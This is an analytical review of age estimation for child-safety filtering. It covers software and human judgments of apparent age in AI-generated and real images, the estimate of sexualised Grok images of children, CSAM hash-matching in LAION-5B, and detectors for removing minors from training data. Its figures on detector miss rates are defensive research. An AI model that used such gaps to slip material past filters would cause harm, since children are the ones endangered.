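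| Generator | MAE with MiVOLO-D1 | MAE with JAM | Correlation (MiVOLO-D1, JAM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Realism | 2.99 years | 3.52 years | 0.984, 0.976 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 3.89 years | 3.58 years | 0.975, 0.986 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 5.26 years | 4.68 years | 0.959, 0.965 |

The high correlations mostly reflect the wide range of ages. Over a range of 68 years, a generator that draws children, adults and pensioners differently will produce a high correlation even if it doesn't show small age differences. When JAM estimated ages in FLUX pictures, the correlation fell to 0.38 among people requested as 20 to 29 and 0.20 among those requested as 30 to 39. It was higher for ages 10 to 19, at 0.83, probably because faces change faster in those years.

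However, the average gap between requested and estimated age for the same group of 10- to 19-year-olds was 4.80 years. Since the estimates still rise with the requested age, this suggests a steady shift in one direction. If the shift is upwards, JAM would estimate an age of about 19 for a picture requested as 14. Human viewers would have to judge whether FLUX made the person look 19 or JAM overestimated the age of someone who looks 14. A filter that passes the picture is working correctly in the first case but has missed a minor in the second.

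Stable Diffusion 3.5 did much better in this age group, with an average gap of 1.92 years, close to the best results on photographs of teenagers in NIST's tests. Either both errors were small for these pictures or they largely cancelled out.

Novikov and colleagues used two age estimators on the same pictures and counted those whose estimated age was more than 11 years from the requested age. With JAM, about 2–3% of the FLUX pictures looked too young by this measure and 3–5% too old. With MiVOLO-D1, the proportions were 8–10% or more. The researchers attribute these extreme cases to stylised or ambiguous faces, but since the pictures were the same, the additional cases with MiVOLO-D1 must come from differences between the estimators.

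Both estimators had their largest average gap on FLUX, which suggests that the gap comes from the generator. But something about the look of FLUX's pictures could instead be misleading both estimators. Novikov and colleagues also report that JAM behaved more erratically on generated faces than on real ones and showed larger differences between demographic groups. They give no matching error figures for real faces, so it is unclear how much worse JAM did on generated ones.

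### Teenagers and young adults who look alike

The age groups nearest to 18 caused problems in a larger audit, *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026). The researchers examined eight generators released between 2023 and 2025, four from Western developers and four from Chinese ones, mainly to find out how words for emotions change who appears in a picture. They used FairFace, a public classifier, to sort 56,000 faces into age groups.

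To check FairFace itself, the researchers generated more pictures with the age group specified in words. "Teenager" stood for 10–19 and "young" for 20–39. Almost all of FairFace's mistakes were between neighbouring groups. The researchers looked through the pictures and found that those requested as teenagers and as young adults were "often visually indistinguishable". They concluded that the errors came largely from the images rather than the classifier.

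If the errors come from FairFace, a developer building a filter can reduce them by using a better estimator. If the pictures of teenagers and young adults really do look alike, no estimator can separate them, and a filter that catches nearly all the apparent teenagers will also block a large share of the young adults.

The audit doesn't provide enough evidence to decide between the two. FairFace also confuses neighbouring age groups on photographs of real people. It was 73% accurate across three sets of these photographs. Its accuracy was 86% on the set without children or adolescents and lower on the two that include them. FairFace is therefore likely to be responsible for at least some of the errors on generated faces.

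The wording of the prompts also accounts for some of the overlap. A "teenager" can be 18 or 19, and someone "young" can look 17. A generator could follow both prompts correctly and produce two pictures of the same apparent age, in which case neither the generator nor the classifier has made a mistake.

Researchers could test the claim by asking people who hadn't seen the prompts to sort the same pictures. Wei and colleagues did this for race, with 19 raters, but not for age. If people could separate teenagers from young adults where FairFace could not, the problem would be the classifier.

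Some support for the claim comes from a study that did collect viewers' age estimates, Castleman and Korolova's (2025) *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*. They requested pictures of Black and White girls aged 10, 14 and 18 from four generators, then had 192 Americans estimate the ages, with six estimates per picture. Two pictures requested as 18 from the same generator were judged to be 24.7 and 18.0 on average. One set of pictures requested as 18 averaged only 15.9. Generators do miss requested ages by several years in both directions, but these results can't show what share of FairFace's errors the images caused.

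Viewers also have biases. For three of the four generators, the Black figures requested as 18 looked 2.2 to 3.5 years older than the White ones. Castleman and Korolova cite earlier research in which people overestimated the ages of real Black children, and acknowledge that the same bias may have affected their raters. The gap could also come from the generators drawing Black girls as older. If the raters were biased, an estimator adjusted to match them would also overestimate Black girls' ages and so protect those girls less.

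None of this measures how often estimators fail around the age of 18. FairFace's 10-to-19 group includes both children and adults, so even a correct answer doesn't establish whether the person looks like a minor. When Creţu and colleagues used FairFace to detect children, they cautiously counted the whole group as children, which also flags everyone who looks 18 or 19.

Wei and colleagues note that age errors tend to average out over many pictures. That makes the estimates good enough for an audit of how often generators depict each group. But a filter classifies each picture separately, and an underestimate that blocks a picture of an adult does not make up for an overestimate that lets through a picture of an apparent 16-year-old.

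### Drawn, stylised and partly visible figures

The portrait studies tested estimators under favourable conditions. Novikov and colleagues requested centred, realistic selfies and told the generators to avoid distorted faces. Wei and colleagues replaced every picture in which their software found no face, which also removed cartoon-like pictures. They replaced less than 2% of each generator's pictures when the prompt included no emotion, but 29% of one generator's pictures and 21% of another's when it included the word for fear, often because the face was partly hidden. An accuracy figure calculated after such replacements leaves out the pictures on which the method failed completely.

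A filter can't discard the pictures on which its age estimator fails. Creţu and colleagues turned several estimators into child detectors by flagging a picture if the lowest age found in it was under 18. If the estimator found no face, the detector classified the picture as containing no child. The version of MiVOLO that also uses bodies did this only if it found neither a face nor a body.

One study shows the effect of that default on pictures from the web. In *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*, Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025) labelled 10,000 pictures by apparent age, including drawings, statues and people whose faces are out of view. They tested Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that returns an age range for each face. It found no face in 15.5% of the pictures that showed a child, so it could identify at most 84.5% of those pictures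 as showing a child, whatever the age threshold.

The service's actual detection rate was 64.1%, with a false alarm rate of 5.1%, when the researchers flagged any face whose age range began below 18. In another 20.4% of the pictures with a child, the service found at least one face but no age range that began below 18. Raising the threshold to catch those pictures increased the detection rate to its maximum of 84.5%, but it also increased the false alarm rate to 72.1%.

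Age estimators make errors on drawings even when the face is visible. Kireev and colleagues cite work by Szasz and colleagues, who labelled 980 faces from children's book illustrations with broad age groups and found that estimators trained on photographs did poorly on these faces. Artists often enlarge eyes and leave out skin texture, which removes or distorts features that an estimator may have learned to use.

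Style also changes how old people look to human viewers. *NPRportrait 1.0* (2020) ran 60 portraits of adults through 11 programs that imitate styles such as engraving, watercolour and oil painting, then compared viewers' age judgments of the results with judgments of the original photographs. One method that copies the texture of a painting made people look older, while a flat graphic style modelled on the work of the artist Julian Opie made them look slightly younger. Viewers chose from four categories, from child to old, so the study can't measure the shifts in years. But it does isolate the effect of style, because each stylised face has an original for comparison.

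These studies include no comparable measurement for drawn or stylised pictures from current generators. The tests of illustrations and hidden faces used mainly existing pictures, and the tests of generated people used mainly realistic portraits. Wei and colleagues also tested no closed-weight models, and Novikov and colleagues didn't request images of anyone younger than 10.

The most useful figure for a filter is how often an estimator puts a person who looks 16 or 17 above a given threshold, and this figure is missing even for realistic portraits. To measure it, researchers would need a set of ordinary generated pictures of people who look between about 14 and 22, with age judgments from many viewers and results from several estimators for each picture. They would count every picture without an estimate as a failure.

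## How reliably do human annotators judge age?

If annotators misjudge age, their errors carry over into any test that uses their estimates as the reference for generated people. Their judgments also underlie the datasets that developers use to train child detectors and the studies of what filtered generators can still generate. Most of what is known about the size of these errors comes from photographs of real people.

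### From individual guesses to a label

*Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets* (2021) lists three ways dataset creators assign ages. They ask the people in the pictures, work out the age from other records (such as a birth date and the date of the photograph), or have annotators estimate it from appearance. Only estimation works for generated people. The datasets that relied on it listed their age categories but didn't explain what training or instructions the annotators had received.

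The question format limits what annotators' answers can show. *Two sources of bias explain errors in facial age estimation* (Clifford, Watson and White, 2018) had viewers type any age from 1 to 99, without telling them the range of ages in the pictures. *Juvenile Age Estimation from Facial Images* (Ferguson and Wilkinson, 2017) used that format for some faces and offered a choice of four age bands for others. Bands are easier for annotators, but the highest band in that study ran from 16 to 20, so correctly choosing it did not show whether the person was a minor.

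The developer then needs a rule for combining answers that disagree. If viewers' estimates for one picture follow a bell curve with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of four years, about 31% of viewers would put the person under 18. The table shows how often different rules would label this picture as showing a minor.

| Rule | Chance of the label "minor" |
|---|---|
| Average of many estimates is under 18 | Almost none |
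| One viewer decides | 31% |
| Majority of three viewers | 23% |
| Any one of three viewers | 67% |
| Any one of five viewers | 84% |

Two teams with equally careful annotators could therefore label the same pictures and report very different numbers of minors. The "any one viewer" rule suits filtering training data if the developer can accept losing pictures of young adults. It also becomes stricter with every viewer added, which makes results hard to compare between studies with panels of different sizes.

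For yes-or-no labels, researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators each flag 10% of the pictures at random, they agree 82% of the time, mostly because both leave a picture unflagged. At that rate, an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44.

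### APPA-REAL, a dataset with both kinds of age

The APPA-REAL dataset, which Agustsson and colleagues released in 2017, contains 7,591 photographs, each with the person's real age and an apparent age. According to *Regression with Comparisons* (2018), the apparent age is the average of about 38 estimates by crowdsourced workers, and the dataset also includes the standard deviation of those estimates.

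*Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation* (2026) gives the standard error of these averages as 0.3 years. The standard error measures how much the average would vary if different groups of workers judged the same picture. It equals s / √n, where s is the standard deviation of the estimates and n is their number. With 38 estimates, a standard error of 0.3 years implies a standard deviation of about 1.8 years, roughly a third of the spread in the laboratory studies described below. With the spread found in those studies, 38 estimates would give a standard error of nearly one year.

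An average can be wrong even when its standard error is small. If 38 workers judge a 17-year-old to be 21 on average, the label is stable but four years too high, and more workers would only make it more stable. APPA-REAL includes real ages, so comparing them with the labels reveals the error.

According to *On the effect of age perception biases for real age regression* (2019), most of the pictures show a single person from the front, but some show whole bodies, turned heads or partly hidden faces. Labels added to the dataset later describe each person's expression and make-up, and give the gender of some of the workers. Researchers can use these labels to check whether, for example, make-up shifts the apparent age away from the real one.

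*Apparent Age Estimation Using Ensemble of Deep Learning Models* (2016) found that annotators disagreed more about the ages of older people. This is encouraging for labelling children, but a large share of the training pictures show people between 20 and 40.

A competition that used these photographs also took the disagreement into account when scoring age estimators. As *DAGER* (2017) explains, the error for each picture was

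ε = 1 − exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²)

where x is the program's estimate and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the human estimates. An estimate three years off scores 0.68 if σ is two years, but only 0.16 if σ is five. The winning program scored 0.2411, roughly what a program would get by missing every average by three-quarters of that picture's standard deviation. It is reasonable not to punish a program for missing an average that people themselves disagree about. For a child filter, though, the score is too lenient, since it forgives errors most readily on faces that some viewers place above 18 and others below.

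### How far off viewers are

Clifford and colleagues had access to passport photographs of 3,968 Australians aged 7 to 70, with 31 males and 31 females at each year of age. They tested 84 people and excluded three who had not followed the instructions. Each of the remaining 81 saw 384 faces. The root mean square error on unobscured photographs was 8.4 years. This measure gives large errors extra weight because it squares the errors before averaging them. If the errors followed a bell curve, the MAE would be about 6.7 years, close to the roughly six years that Clifford and colleagues cite from other large studies.

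Viewers tended to overestimate the ages of young faces and underestimate those of old ones, partly because their estimates shifted towards the age of the face they had just seen. The shift was up to 3.3 years when the two faces were about 31 years apart in age. In a random sequence of people aged 7 to 70, the face before a teenager's usually belongs to someone older, so the teenager tends to look older.

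Annotation projects can reduce this problem by showing the pictures to each annotator in a different random order, so that the errors partly cancel when the estimates are averaged. Shuffling doesn't help if the whole queue is unusual, for example because software selected pictures of suspected minors. In another of the team's experiments, people of about 38 looked younger among faces aged 7 to 38 than among older faces. The difference was significant only when grey patches covered part of the face, so the effect may matter most for unclear pictures.

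Ganel, Mazuz and colleagues (2026), in *A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs*, separate two things that the MAE combines. One is bias, the gap between the average guess and the person's real age, and the other is the spread of individual guesses around that average. If viewers guess 35, 37 and 39 for a woman of 34, the bias is +3 years, and the guesses differ from their average of 37 by a mean of 1.3 years. The MAE is 3 years, and it would still be 3 if all three viewers had guessed 37.

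In one experiment, 30 students judged 240 faces. In another, researchers analysed guesses about 141 faces from 70 people recruited online. The mean absolute error was about 5.9 years in the first and 7.0 in the second, and the spread around the average guess was 4.7 and 5.4 years. Ganel and colleagues write that, across studies, viewers judge young adults about four years older than they are and old adults about five years younger. Averaging over many annotators removes most of the spread but does not reduce this bias. All the faces in Ganel and colleagues' own experiments were of white adults, so the figures may not hold for other groups.

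*Your ID, please?* had 68 observers judge the ages of women aged 18 to 21, the ages nearest the legal age limit. Of these observers, 78% overestimated by more than a year on average, 12% were within a year and 10% underestimated by more than a year. One observer overestimated by 15 years. More observers overestimated when the women wore make-up, a face mask or both.

The effect of this bias depends on how the labels are used. Under the legal tests based on a viewer's impression, a generated figure who looks 21 counts as an adult, even if many real 17-year-olds look the same. A training-data filter, however, has to find real minors. If annotators label photographs of 17-year-olds as 21, those photographs stay in the dataset, and a detector trained on the labels will tend to miss similar ones.

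### The viewer's age and the subject's smile

People may judge their own age group best, but the evidence is mixed. *Contextual and own-age effects in age perception* found that older adults made larger errors than younger adults overall, especially on young faces. Clifford and colleagues found similar biases in students and in people aged 34 to 59, though the students had a larger advantage on younger faces. In Ferguson and Wilkinson's study of children's faces, the viewer's age made no apparent difference. Ganel and colleagues consider the evidence for an own-age advantage scarce. Hiring young annotators might help a little with faces near 18, but a project would have to check this on people of known age.

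Smiling makes real people look older, probably because it creates wrinkles around the eyes. The effect weakens with age and also appears in software estimates. Hareli and David's generated figures looked younger when they smiled in one experiment, so a correction based on photographs of real people could make age labels for generated people less accurate.

Software seems to be getting better than individual viewers at judging age, at least for adults. Ganel and colleagues ran ten open-source estimators on the 240 faces from the student experiment. The programs' estimates differed from their group average by 4.1 years, compared with 4.7 for the students. People did better only on faces over 70. The programs still had larger biases than people, as in Ganel and colleagues' 2022 comparison, but the new study reports this only for faces aged 40 and above.

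The bias varies widely around the average, depending on the program. For adults aged 20 to 39, it ranged from 0.9 years too low with DEX to 6.4 years too high with FaceAge, which was designed for medical use. The second version of MiVOLO overestimated by 1.7 years. These comparisons include no minors, so they don't justify replacing annotators with software when labeling ages around 18.

### Judging children and teenagers

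Ferguson and Wilkinson concluded that accuracy was poor in their online survey, one of the larger tests with children's faces. They showed 504 people 30 photographs of white European children aged 0 to 16, cropped to the face and hair. When asked for an exact age, viewers were right 16.5% of the time and within one year 42.8% of the time. When asked for an age band instead, they chose correctly for 65.5% of the faces. Some estimates were as much as 14 years too high. The 41 people who worked with children, mostly teachers, did no better than the rest.

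Ratnayake, Obertová and colleagues (2014) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The juvenile face as a suitable age indicator in child pornography cases*. On 50 faces of girls and young women aged 10 to 19, experts had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 1.63 years, and a computer program had an MAE of 1.47 years. Ferguson and Wilkinson report that non-experts in that study had an MAE of 1.84 years.

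The two results are closer than the conclusions suggest. If errors follow a bell curve, an MAE of 1.84 years means about 17% of guesses are correct to the year and 48% are within one year, which is near what Ferguson and Wilkinson found. An error of that size is small for deciding whether a child is nearer 10 or 15, but too large for deciding whether someone is under 18. Even at the experts' MAE of 1.63 years, about 31% of people who had just turned 17 would be judged 18 or over.

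Shop and bar staff often mistake minors for adults. In a 2001 study that Clifford and colleagues cite, people who sold alcohol judged 56% of the 16-year-old girls and 38% of the 16-year-old boys to be at least 18.

### Professionals and physically mature people

Courts have often asked doctors whether a person in a sexual image is under 18. *The difficult issue of age assessment on pedo-pornographic material* (Cattaneo, Ritz Timme and colleagues, 2009) tested such judgments in Italy and Germany, using pictures of 11 women known to be adults. *Evaluation of Images Marked as Child Abuse by Digital Systems* (Liman, Kayhan and Yıldırım, 2025) reports the results.

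| Group | Wrong in Italy | Wrong in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic specialists | 40% | 50% |
| Paediatricians | 73% | 95% |
| Gynaecologists | 69% | 91% |
| People outside medicine | 50% | 76% |

Medical training alone did not help. But every woman in the study was an adult, so it measured only how often adults were mistaken for minors, and someone who answered "adult" every time would have had a perfect score. The alcohol sellers made the opposite mistake, judging minors to be adults. Their customers are mostly adults, whereas doctors who assess suspected abuse images may expect to see minors, and these expectations could explain part of the difference.

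Visible physical development is a poor guide to age because puberty starts and ends at different ages, and many people are physically mature well before 18. Forensic witnesses nevertheless commonly cited one late stage of development as evidence that a person was under 18. *Tanner stage 4 breast development in adults* (2012) describes this claim as unsupported by clinical experience. Cattaneo and colleagues warned that relying on sexual maturation "can be very dangerous".

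Liman and colleagues also reviewed forensic reports on 349 photographs and videos from 67 Turkish court cases. Automated systems had flagged all of them as showing children. The forensic specialists judged 23.5% very probably under 18, 8.6% possibly under 18 and 35.8% over 18. They could not decide on the remaining 32.1%. They reached a decision on only 38.5% of low-quality images, compared with 69% of good ones.

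The researchers conclude that the automated systems were right about only a third of the material. This conclusion assumes the specialists were right, which nobody could check, and does not count any minors among the undecided third. Still, the option to leave a case undecided is useful in a labelling project, because without it annotators would have had to guess on 112 items, and nobody could have told those guesses from other labels.

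Police staff disagree too. *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues, 2017) compared the decisions of one researcher and four British police employees, using between 1,212 and 2,233 images for each pair, and found both considerable agreement and considerable disagreement. Age explains only part of the disagreement, because the coders had to decide whether an image was indecent as well as whether it showed a child. In group discussions, the coders traced most of the difficulty to the victim's stage of development and the ambiguous context of some images.

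### The estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children

In January 2026, such judgments became the basis of a widely reported statistic about Grok, a chatbot by Elon Musk's company xAI that can create and edit pictures on the social network X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online hate and abuse, published *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The report estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026, including some 23,000 of children.

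Its researchers randomly sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million images. An AI tool classed 12,995, or 65%, as photorealistic sexualised images of people. To find children, they used what they call an AI-assisted process and then checked the images by hand to confirm that the person was "clearly under the age of 18". They counted 101 such images, about 0.5% of the sample, and scaled this up to an estimated 23,338 in the full set.

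Random sampling adds modest uncertainty. For a count of 101 in a random sample, a 95% interval runs from about 81 to 121, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images in the full collection. The interval for the 3 million figure is only about 1% either way.

Classification errors could be larger. The Center for Countering Digital Hate reports an F1 score of 95% for its tool for identifying sexualised images. This score combines precision P and detection rate R as 2PR / (P + R). If the tool misses as many images as it wrongly flags, the estimated total is about right. But the same score is possible if nearly all its errors are false alarms or nearly all are misses, so the true total could be anywhere from about 2.7 to 3.3 million.

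The count of children is more sensitive to mistakes because it is small. The sample contained nearly 12,900 other sexualised images, and wrongly judging 0.5% of those as showing minors would add 64 to the count. The manual check should have removed most such errors, but it could not recover children whom the AI-assisted process had missed. If that process found, hypothetically, 80% of them, the true number would be around 29,000.

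The word "clearly" also lowers the count, since it excludes many people who look 16 or 17. On balance, the estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of apparent minors is more likely to be too low than too high. It is not an estimate of CSAM, because the definition of "sexualised" included people in underwear or swimwear and the researchers took steps to avoid viewing illegal material.

Some of the pictures were edited photographs of real children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes a case in which a user had Grok change a girl's "before-school selfie" to show her in a bikini. The researchers did not collect the prompts or the original pictures, so they judged every person's age by appearance alone.

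The New York Times (2026) separately analyzed 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. It used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content, then checked a selection manually. The analysis did not sort the images by age, so it can't confirm or contradict the figure for children.

xAI does not appear to have answered the estimate directly, and Engadget promised to update its story if a response arrived. The company had already changed the product. According to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*, X limited image generation to paying users on 9 January and announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images were still publicly accessible.

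### Protecting the annotators

Looking at abusive images for a living can cause lasting psychological harm. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American content moderators who said the work had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. Age labelling adds to the burden because annotators have to look closely at the person in each image, and several annotators have to view the same image to produce a reliable label.

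The five coders in Kloess and colleagues' study reviewed more than 300,000 images between them. They had no time limits and could withdraw at any point. The four police employees had access to monthly sessions with an in-house psychologist and counsellor, and all four used them. This suggests they wanted support, but the study was not designed to test whether the sessions prevented harm.

Reducing the number of viewings protects analysts more directly. British police have a database that lets them recognise known abuse images by their hashes, short codes calculated from the files, so analysts don't need to classify the same picture again. This helps little with newly generated images, which have no earlier record.

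Labelling projects can also reduce the number of viewings by showing a picture to a third annotator only when the first two disagree. Having three annotators judge each of 10,000 pictures takes 30,000 viewings. If the first two disagree on 10% of the pictures, this method takes 21,000 and produces the same majority labels.

Annotators can often judge age without seeing the sexual content. A program can crop the picture to the face and hair, as Ferguson and Wilkinson did for other reasons, while a separate detector assesses the rest. Hiding part of the picture makes age judgments somewhat less accurate. In Clifford and colleagues' experiment, the typical error rose from 8.4 to 10.8 years when grey patches hid half of the picture. Liman and colleagues' specialists could decide on only 20% of images that showed little of the person, compared with 70.8% of the others. Cropping also removes context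 that contributes to a viewer's overall impression, and the law relies on that impression for generated people. The face should be enough for most pictures of young children, and a project could show annotators the full image only in the few cases they can't decide from the crop.

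## Can every image of a minor be removed from a scraped training set?

Human annotators can label thousands of pictures, but the datasets that developers scrape from the web contain billions, so software has to do most of the filtering. It can find copies of abuse images already known to investigators mostly by comparing files. Ordinary pictures of children, such as school photographs and holiday snaps, are much harder to find because nobody has a list of them and the software has to judge who looks under 18.

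### Matching known abuse images

Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes, short codes calculated from known abuse images. A developer can calculate the hash of every picture in a dataset and remove any picture whose hash is on a list, without anyone having to look at the pictures.

A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, changes completely if even one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, changes only slightly when somebody resizes or re-saves a picture. Two pictures match if their hashes differ by less than a threshold that the developer sets. A looser threshold finds more altered copies but also flags more unrelated pictures. Neither kind of hash can find an abuse image that no organisation has catalogued.

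The best-known case is LAION-5B, a list of about 5.8 billion links to captioned web images. The non-profit LAION published it in 2022 after filtering the links for illegal content, and the developers of Stable Diffusion used it for training. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) reported finding CSAM among the linked images. According to 404 Media, outside experts confirmed 1,008 of the 3,226 suspected instances. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says the researchers mainly used hash matching and did not view any abuse images. Some of the material came from mainstream social media sites.

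LAION withdrew the dataset at once and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) checked the dataset against 16.2 million hashes from the IWF and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and a shorter list from Thiel, and removed 2,236 matching links, or about 0.00004% of the dataset. It also used automatic filters to remove 65 million links from one version and 176 million from a stricter one, mostly to reduce sexual content.

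There may have been more links to CSAM known to LAION's partners than the 2,236 that LAION calls an upper bound. LAION chose that term because many of the links were probably already dead, but it compared cryptographic hashes, so it would have missed a known image that somebody had resized or re-saved. The two organisations' lists produced at most 1,147 matches between them, so at least 1,089 of the removed links came only from Thiel's list. Without his investigation, the same procedure would have left about half of the removed links in place. LAION concluded that automatic filters were not reliable enough alone and recommended that other developers obtain hash lists.

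Cleaning a dataset does not change models already trained on it. In ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised LAION's improvements but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". The company Runway had just taken down an older version of Stable Diffusion.

Amazon said it scanned training data for known CSAM using an "over-inclusive threshold" that produced many false positives. In the first half of 2025, it sent 380,000 reports marked as related to generative AI to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of suspected CSAM in the United States. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* points out that all of these reports came from the scans and none concerned AI-generated material, although press coverage treated them as evidence of large numbers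 of AI-generated abuse images.

Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reported that Amazon removed the material before training. A loose threshold suits that purpose, because wrongly dropping a harmless picture from a huge dataset does almost no harm, but it causes trouble when every match also goes to investigators. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports included neither the file nor its hash, so it could not separate real matches from mistakes. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* put the 2025 total at more than a million AI-related reports, the "vast majority" from Amazon.

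### Ten thousand pictures labelled by hand

To measure how well software finds ordinary pictures of children, researchers need a set of images in which people have already identified the children. Kireev and colleagues built theirs from Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a Google dataset of captioned web images. They downloaded 2.27 million of its images, kept the 42% in which an object detector found people, and drew 10,000 of those at random.

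Two of the researchers labelled every picture, marking it as showing a child if they thought it more likely than not that at least one person in it was under 18. They judged by appearance alone, without looking up who anybody was. After discussing their disagreements, they had 1,675 pictures with a child, 8,262 without and 63 on which they still disagreed.

The reported Cohen's kappa of about 0.98 seems to measure the two raters' agreement after their discussions, since the formula gives that value for 63 disagreements in 10,000. Such high agreement would be remarkable for a judgment that depends on apparent age, and the raters probably agreed less often when working alone. Tests on the set are also slightly easier because they leave out the 63 disputed pictures, and the set excludes any child the object detector missed.

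The best detector in that first study found 75.3% of the pictures with a child, with a false alarm rate of 8.2%. It combined Amazon's face-based service with DeepSeek-V3, a language model that used only the captions, and flagged a picture if either did. DeepSeek alone found only 45.9%, but these included 11.2% that Amazon's service had missed, often because the caption mentioned a child whose face was hidden. The combination still missed pictures in which the face was out of view and nothing in the caption indicated a child.

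### More than 20 detectors compared

Creţu and colleagues then tested more than 20 detectors on the same pictures. They added 2,000 pictures from LAION-Face, a subset of LAION pictures in which software had found a human face, and labelled them in the same way. Of these, 237 showed a child, 1,748 did not, and the labellers disagreed on 15.

Some detectors estimate age from the face, or from the face and body. Others ask LLaVA, an open vision-language model, a question about the picture. Caption-based detectors either ask a language model whether the caption suggests a child or search the caption for words associated with children. The researchers also combined detectors, as in the earlier study. The table lists the detector with the highest detection rate for each type of input.

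| Test set | Input | Best detector | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision | Seconds per picture | Fee per 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Caption | DeepSeek-V3 | 58.8% | 5.9% | 66.7% | 7.3 | $0.04 |
| CC3M | Picture | LLaVA | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.0% | 0.16 | None (own hardware) |
| CC3M | Both | LLaVA with word search | 93.9% | 35.0% | 35.2% | 0.17 | None (own hardware) |
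| LAION-Face | Caption | DeepSeek-V3 | 67.5% | 7.0% | 56.5% | 7.0 | $0.05 |
| LAION-Face | Picture | Amazon Rekognition | 86.1% | 7.1% | 62.2% | 0.52 | $1.00 |
| LAION-Face | Both | Amazon Rekognition with DeepSeek-V3 | 92.4% | 13.3% | 48.5% | 7.5 | $1.05 |

No detector found every child. The 93.9% figure is based on 1,675 pictures and is uncertain by about one percentage point either way. The 92.4% figure is based on only 237 and is uncertain by more than three. Both are probably slightly too high, because the researchers picked the best of many detectors using the same pictures they used to calculate the scores.

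How well face-based age estimation finds children depends heavily on the image collection. Amazon's service found 86.1% of the children in LAION-Face but 61.0% in CC3M under the same rule, presumably because every LAION-Face picture contains a face that software can find. MiVOLO found 59.1% of the children in LAION-Face whether it used faces alone or bodies as well as faces. LLaVA, which does not need to find a face first, did much better than Amazon's service on CC3M.

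Adding captions raised the best image-based result by about six percentage points on each test set. Searching captions for words is fast and free but crude. A narrow search found 10.6% of the children in CC3M, and a broad search for whole words found 46.0%. The broad search found only 32.5% in LAION-Face, probably because its captions hadn't been cleaned. DeepSeek did better on LAION-Face than on CC3M, so a language model may handle messy captions better than a word search does.

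Finding the last few children produces many more false alarms. A variant of LLaVA paired with a broad search for whole words found 92.1% of the children in CC3M, with a false alarm rate of 15.6%. Matching parts of words as well raised the detection rate to 94.0% and the false alarm rate to 32.4%. This found about 32 more pictures with a child but produced nearly 1,400 more false alarms.

LLaVA is a small model by the standards of late 2026, and a newer one would probably do better, but size alone may not help much. Using only the picture, a version with 13 billion parameters found 88.3% of the children in CC3M, while a comparable version with 7 billion found 90.0%.

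### Why another team reached 99%

Caetano, dos Santos and colleagues (2025) also used LLaVA in *Neglected Risks* and reported a detection rate of 99.0%, with a false alarm rate of 24.4%. They mainly wanted to protect children's privacy, so they sought to remove only photographs in which someone could identify a real child. They told the model to ignore drawings and children whose faces were not visible, which are among the hardest cases in the benchmark by Creţu and colleagues.

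Their test pictures were also easier. The researchers searched the text of #PraCegoVer, a collection of Brazilian Instagram posts, for words connected with themes such as childhood, family and school. From the results, they chose by hand 701 pictures of identifiable children and 663 pictures without children, some of which were deliberately confusing. The test was therefore unlikely to include a child in the background of an unrelated picture whose text gave no hint of one. The 99.0% was the best result from 72 combinations of model, setting and question that the team tried on the same pictures.

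The same model and question did much worse on 100,000 photographs from Open Images, a collection of pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with a detection rate of 71.7% and a false alarm rate of 16.2%. Caetano and colleagues examined the errors and found that some misses were teenagers who looked like adults, but they attributed many errors to the collection's labels. Some annotators had labelled adult women as girls, for example, so the model was marked wrong for correctly passing over those pictures. The labels may also have included children facing away from the camera, whom the model had been told to ignore. The true detection rate is therefore probably above 71.7%, but nobody has counted how many errors came from the labels.

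The team then ran the model on all 272,245 pictures that remained in #PraCegoVer after cleaning, and it flagged 41,900 of them, or 15.39%. We can't calculate from this how many pictures show children, because we don't know how often the model wrongly flagged pictures without them. That rate was 24.4% in the test, which included deliberately confusing pictures. It must have been lower on the full collection, because at 24.4% the model would have flagged more than 15.39% of the pictures even if none showed children.

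### How many pictures remain

The best detection rates sound high until one applies them to a dataset of the size that developers use. About 42% of the pictures in CC3M contain people, and 16.9% of those show a child, so children appear in about 7% of the whole collection. If the share is the same in a dataset of 2 billion pictures, then

2,000,000,000 × 0.07 = 140,000,000 pictures show a child

140,000,000 × 0.061 = 8,540,000 of them remain after filtering

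The filter that Creţu and colleagues actually applied to LAION-Face detected 87.3% of the images of children. At that rate, nearly 18 million would remain. The 7% share of images showing children is a guess for any other dataset, since datasets differ in how many people they contain. But even if children appeared in only 1% of the images, the best filter would leave more than a million.

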